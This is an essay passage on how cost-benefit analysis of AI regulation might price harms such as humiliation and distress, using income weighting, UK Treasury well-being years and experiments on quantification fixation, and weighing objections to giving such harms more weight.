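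Answers also depend on income. A rich man may offer more than a poor one to avoid the same humiliation simply because he has more money. Posner and Sunstein partly defend this, arguing that a rule that makes poor people pay for more safety than they want leaves them with less for things they need more. Their argument makes sense for a car buyer who pays for the safety features. It is much less convincing for a cleaner whose employer's software degrades her, since she isn't buying anything and someone else would bear the cost of stopping it.

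Analysts can correct for income. American agencies value every death the same, whatever the victim's income. British officials can apply a weight, for which HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for judging spending proposals, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

A group with half the national median gets a weight of about 2.46, and one with twice the median gets about 0.41. If people in the poorer group would pay £40 to avoid a humiliation and people in the richer group would pay £240, the weighted amounts are about £98 and £97. Almost all of the sixfold difference was therefore due to wealth.

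Who holds the right matters even more. If a company is free to use a student's face, the harm is valued at what she would pay to stop it, which is limited by how much money she has. If she has the right to control its use, the value is what the company would have to pay for her consent, and she may refuse any sum. *Rationality or Rationalism?*, a critique of cost-benefit analysis, notes that this second amount can be infinite. It adds that some people reject both questions on moral grounds, and that survey researchers routinely deal with these "protest responses". Discarding such answers may exclude the people who care most, while recording them as zero treats a refusal to sell as indifference.

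Every price depends on an earlier legal or moral judgement about who should hold the right, which no survey can settle. For sexualised fakes, laws that require consent have largely given that right to the person depicted. An analyst who asks victims what they would pay to be left alone is therefore asking the wrong question, and will probably get too low a figure.

### Well-being years

What people would pay for something can also be a poor guide to how much better off it would make them, as Sunstein (2007) acknowledges in *Willingness to Pay vs. Welfare*. He has since accepted that measuring welfare directly would be better in principle, though he thinks it is still hard in practice.

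The British government prices such harms using the well-being year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) sets the standard value of a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. That figure seems to be current. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 text and announced no replacement, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

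This unit suits distress that is spread thinly over many people. Suppose a companion chatbot leaves 400,000 users slightly lonelier, lowering their life satisfaction by 0.1 points for six months:

400,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 years = 20,000 WELLBYs

20,000 × £13,000 = £260 million

Suppose it also causes severe depression in 50 users, lowering each one's life satisfaction by four points for two years. That is 400 WELLBYs, or £5.2 million. The total harm from the mild loneliness is valued at 50 times as much, though hardly any of the 400,000 users affected would think of suing, and an assessor who looked at one user at a time would not rate the harm as serious.

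Some people will find this result absurd because they don't believe that any number of slightly lonely evenings can outweigh 50 ruined lives. Analysts who share that view can report the severe cases separately. A more practical problem is checking whether the loss really is 0.1 points. If it were 0.02, the £260 million would fall to £52 million, and researchers would need a very large trial to tell a 0.02-point loss from a 0.1-point one. They couldn't just compare users with non-users, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use such a chatbot.

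The price also depends on the valuation method. In the Treasury's guidance, life-satisfaction data from people who had experienced sewage flooding outside the home gave a value of £13,000–20,000 per incident, while a survey about hypothetical risks gave £7,200. The guidance suggests that the values differ partly because the first method used real floods. A survey about hypothetical humiliation could also give too low a value, because people may underestimate it until it happens to them.

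WELLBYs measure distress better than they measure dignity. Someone who has grown used to degrading treatment may report being fairly satisfied with life, and the method would then record little or no harm. Like the Home Office's crime costs, it also misses a humiliation the victim never discovers.

Analysts who dislike valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 can still use WELLBYs in cost-effectiveness analysis. In one of the Treasury's invented examples, a support programme costs £1,000 per WELLBY and another costs about £3,200.

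### What happens when only one side has numbers

The argument for pricing assumes that people neglect whatever has no number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this assumption in *Does counting change what counts?*, using 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. People chose between two options, each better in one respect and worse in the other. The researchers randomly varied which quality they gave as a number, and described the other in words, symbols or a bar chart.

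People shifted towards whichever option did better on the quality with the number, a bias the researchers call "quantification fixation". In the table, each row follows one of the two options:

| Option | Share choosing it when its strength had the number | Share choosing it when its weakness had the number |
|---|---|---|
| Better-rated but dearer hotel | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Employee likelier to advance but also to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% |
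| Job candidate better at maths but worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with better finances but a weaker culture score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The job candidates were real people, and participants earned a bonus if the one they picked did well in a quiz. The charity choices decided where the researchers sent a real dollar. So the bias persisted when choices had consequences, although small ones.

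The experiment on employees is the most relevant to risk assessments because it also tested choices in which both qualities had numbers and choices in which neither did. When both had numbers, 27.9% of participants chose the employee more likely to advance, which was not significantly different from the 32.7% who did so when neither had a number. The share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement had a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying did. Participants didn't lack information, because they had a key that translated the words into numbers ("almost certain" meant 95%, for example).

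Chang and colleagues think the main reason for this bias is that numbers are easier to compare. The bias weakened when the researchers used awkward scores such as 51/68 instead of 75/100. It was stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, who are presumably common in finance ministries and engineering teams. Giving a range instead of a single figure did not remove the bias, so an agency can't fix the problem just by reporting the uncertainty in its cost estimates.

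If officials react the same way, a report that gives a rule's costs in euros and its protection of dignity in words will bias them against the rule. The European Commission's analysis of the Digital Omnibus had this form. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a similar habit among the British Treasury's own officials, a continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios, as a problem. Under the new manual, a proposal whose priced benefits fall short of its costs may still be worth adopting for its unpriced ones. That instruction may not be enough, since participants in the experiments showed the bias even with a key in front of them.

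These findings may not apply to AI risk assessments. None of the experiments concerned humiliation or AI, and the participants spent a few minutes on decisions that officials might discuss for months. Chang and colleagues suggest that the bias might disappear or even reverse in moral choices, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers. For example, a minister who has just read one girl's account of being undressed by her classmates may care very little about compliance costs.

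The findings support either adding numbers for the harms or removing numbers from the costs. They count against Bayefsky's preferred form of her approach, which prices the costs but describes dignity in words. The numbers for harms need not be prices, though. Chen (2018), in *What's in a Number*, argues that cost-benefit analysis is defined by converting effects into money and adding them up, not by using numbers. Officials could keep Bayefsky's descriptions and add how many people a harm would affect, how long it would last and how victims rated its severity. It is unknown whether readers would give 20,000 victims as much weight as €300 million, because the employee experiment expressed both qualities as percentages.

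Removing the numbers from the costs would also restore the balance, but officials would then know less about something they can measure fairly well. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* recommends stressing the size of effects that can be neither priced nor counted. The experiments have little bearing on strict limits, since lawmakers who forbid an act are not weighing its harms against its benefits.

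### The case against more weight

Many people accept that these harms are real but don't want assessors to give them more weight. One reason is that the harms have no clear limits. It is clear what counts as a death, but almost anything can distress or demean someone. DeLong made this complaint about rights and things that people "specially value", arguing that if nobody may question such a claim on grounds of cost, everyone becomes entitled to as much as they say they want. A company might then face a growing list of affronts to dignity with no way of telling which ones matter.

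This objection is serious when assessors give weight to the mere word "dignity", but much weaker when they weigh a defined harm. English tribunals have sorted injured feelings into compensation bands for more than 20 years, and a precise description of the kind Bayefsky wants is easier to challenge than a vague one. Pricing a harm also discourages exaggeration, because anyone who calls the harm enormous has to give an amount and defend it. Cost estimates can be stretched too, especially when officials rely on companies' own forecasts, as the Commission did for the Digital Omnibus.

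The objection about free speech is more fundamental. Posner and Sunstein list things that some people would pay to ban on moral grounds, including pornography, hate speech, contraceptives, same-sex marriage and certain religious practices. If offence counts as a harm and willingness to pay measures it, a large or wealthy group could outbid a small one for the right to speak or worship. An AI company that gave heavy weight to offence might stop its chatbot from discussing religion or criticising a government.

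Posner and Sunstein reply that agencies should ignore preferences that conflict with the constitution or with statutes, and that anyone who wants a stricter limit can count moral objections only where an act harms others. These replies work, but they weaken the theory. A consistent believer in adding up welfare would have to count the distress of people who hate same-sex marriage, as Posner and Sunstein more or less admit. The reason for excluding that distress is a view about what people have a right to do, so even the leading advocates of pricing rely on limits that no amount of money can override.

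For most AI harms, assessors can fairly easily separate what happens to the person whom a system depicts, accuses or distresses from the feelings of people who merely dislike that such content exists, and count only the first. They would count a fake nude of a private citizen but not an essay that offends its readers. Political satire is harder, because a cartoon that humiliates a minister harms an identifiable person and is also speech that a democracy needs. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, also points out that a rule may protect a value such as dignity in one way and damage it in another, as when a filter meant to protect abuse victims stops them from describing what happened to them.

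The last objection is that attention is scarce and deaths should come first. In the same 1981 collection as DeLong's reply, three economists at the Federal Trade Commission argued that refusing to put dollar values on safety can lead to more deaths, because governments then overlook programmes that would save more people for the same money. Strong feelings can make this worse, and few things provoke them as reliably as a sexualised picture of a child. According to *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people judge badly when they look at cases in isolation or react with intense emotion, and cost-benefit analysis helps to correct this.

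But this argument supports comparing harms, and officials can't compare a harm that the assessment leaves out. Suppose a regulator can spend £10 million on either laboratory inspections that prevent five deaths or enforcement that prevents 8,000 humiliations. Enforcement is the better choice only if preventing 1,600 humiliations is worth at least as much as preventing one death. People would disagree about that, but they now have a clear question to argue about. Officials are more likely to neglect deaths when they can invoke dignity without saying how much of it is at stake, because they can then let it outweigh anything.

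Protecting people from humiliation also doesn't always take resources away from preventing deaths. The engineers who stop an image generator from making nude images of strangers are rarely the biologists who test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The two kinds of work do compete for some resources, such as a safety team's last weeks before a release or a legislature's time. Someone then has to choose, and even a rough figure for the harm of humiliation would help them see when preventing deaths should come first.
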